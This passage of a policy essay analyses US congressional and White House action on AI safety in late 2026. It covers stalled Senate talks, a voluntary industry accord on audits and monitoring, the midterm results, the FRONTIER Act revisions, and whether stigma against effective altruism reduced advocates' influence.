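Congress also had little time. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that the House planned to be away from mid-September until early November. More than 100 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican with his own "kill switch" bill, told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing an AI bill before the midterms would be impossible.

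By 29 September, the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold he was frustrated that the negotiators had no bipartisan agreement (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

The same day, Cruz blocked Warner's attempt to pass a bill without a recorded vote. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he argued that the bill gave too much power to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted Congress to address differing state laws, avoid haste and keep the US ahead of China.

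Cruz is a useful test of EA stigma because he had invoked it in 2024, when he named the movement in a complaint about staff paid by outside groups. He could have done so again two years later, just after the memo became public, but he gave other reasons. He was also negotiating a power to block unsafe models, which suggests that his hostility to EA-funded groups did not stop him from considering a policy they wanted.

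Stigma could still have affected Congress through Trump, because his opposition made Republicans less likely to support a bill and the memo's author wrote with him in mind. But Trump had promised in 2023 to revoke Biden's AI order, and he called fears of AI a hoax the week before the memo began circulating, so the memo may have hardened his opposition but did not create it.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that most attempts to change federal policy fail, especially when the administration opposes them. Even with an excellent reputation, AI safety advocates would have needed unusual luck to pass a law against Trump's wishes in a few weeks.

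### The White House accord

The main federal agreement that autumn was voluntary. On 29 September Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Amodei, Brockman, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring within each company, an internal team to check safeguards, outside auditors, and an independent committee of directors to receive reports of problems.

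Advocates had wanted outside audits in California and won them in Illinois. But the accord has no penalties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Its text says it might "over time" make sense to turn the steps into laws. That could help advocates if a later Congress acted on it, but Johnson was already citing the accord as a substitute for new rules.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, and the incidents that other companies then disclosed, probably did more than lobbying to bring about the accord. But Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft before the break-in, so the break-in wasn't why they began working on frontier rules.

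The accord is also hard to reconcile with either the view that the attacks on EA shut advocates out or the view that advocates were winning. Amodei signed it with the president during the attacks, but it consisted of promises instead of the law that many advocates wanted. Company leaders may have accepted voluntary audits for their own reasons, such as reassuring the public before a stock market listing.

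### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56 to 44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members. Its leaders want it to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act by the start of December. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with little human involvement. Both changes brought the bill closer to what many AI safety advocates wanted, but Obernolte had not agreed to them, so she risked losing the bill's most important Republican.

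In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported on 2 December that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. State politicians also disagreed with Washington over how long Congress should block their rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, complained that the three-year block in the original bill was "a lifetime in AI".

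AI safety advocates are only partly responsible for Congress's new interest in AI. Opposition to data centres also gave Democrats a popular reason to talk about AI, and 43 cities voted to restrict the centres. A new member of Congress could satisfy many voters who oppose data centres by supporting regulation of electricity prices and construction.

Advocates can't take much credit for the Democratic majority either, since it came mostly from anger about prices and the war. But they had bills and supporters ready when politicians became interested.

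The new Democratic majority can't pass strong AI rules alone. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would need at least 11 Senate Republicans and about 31 more House votes than they had secured by December.

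EA's reputation among Republicans could therefore matter more in 2027 than it did in 2026. Some Republicans already support binding rules. Senator Josh Hawley wants compulsory testing before release, and Representative Nathaniel Moran co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act and helps lead the new caucus. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. If Republicans like these withdrew their support and privately gave EA as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence of lost influence than anything the administration posted in September.
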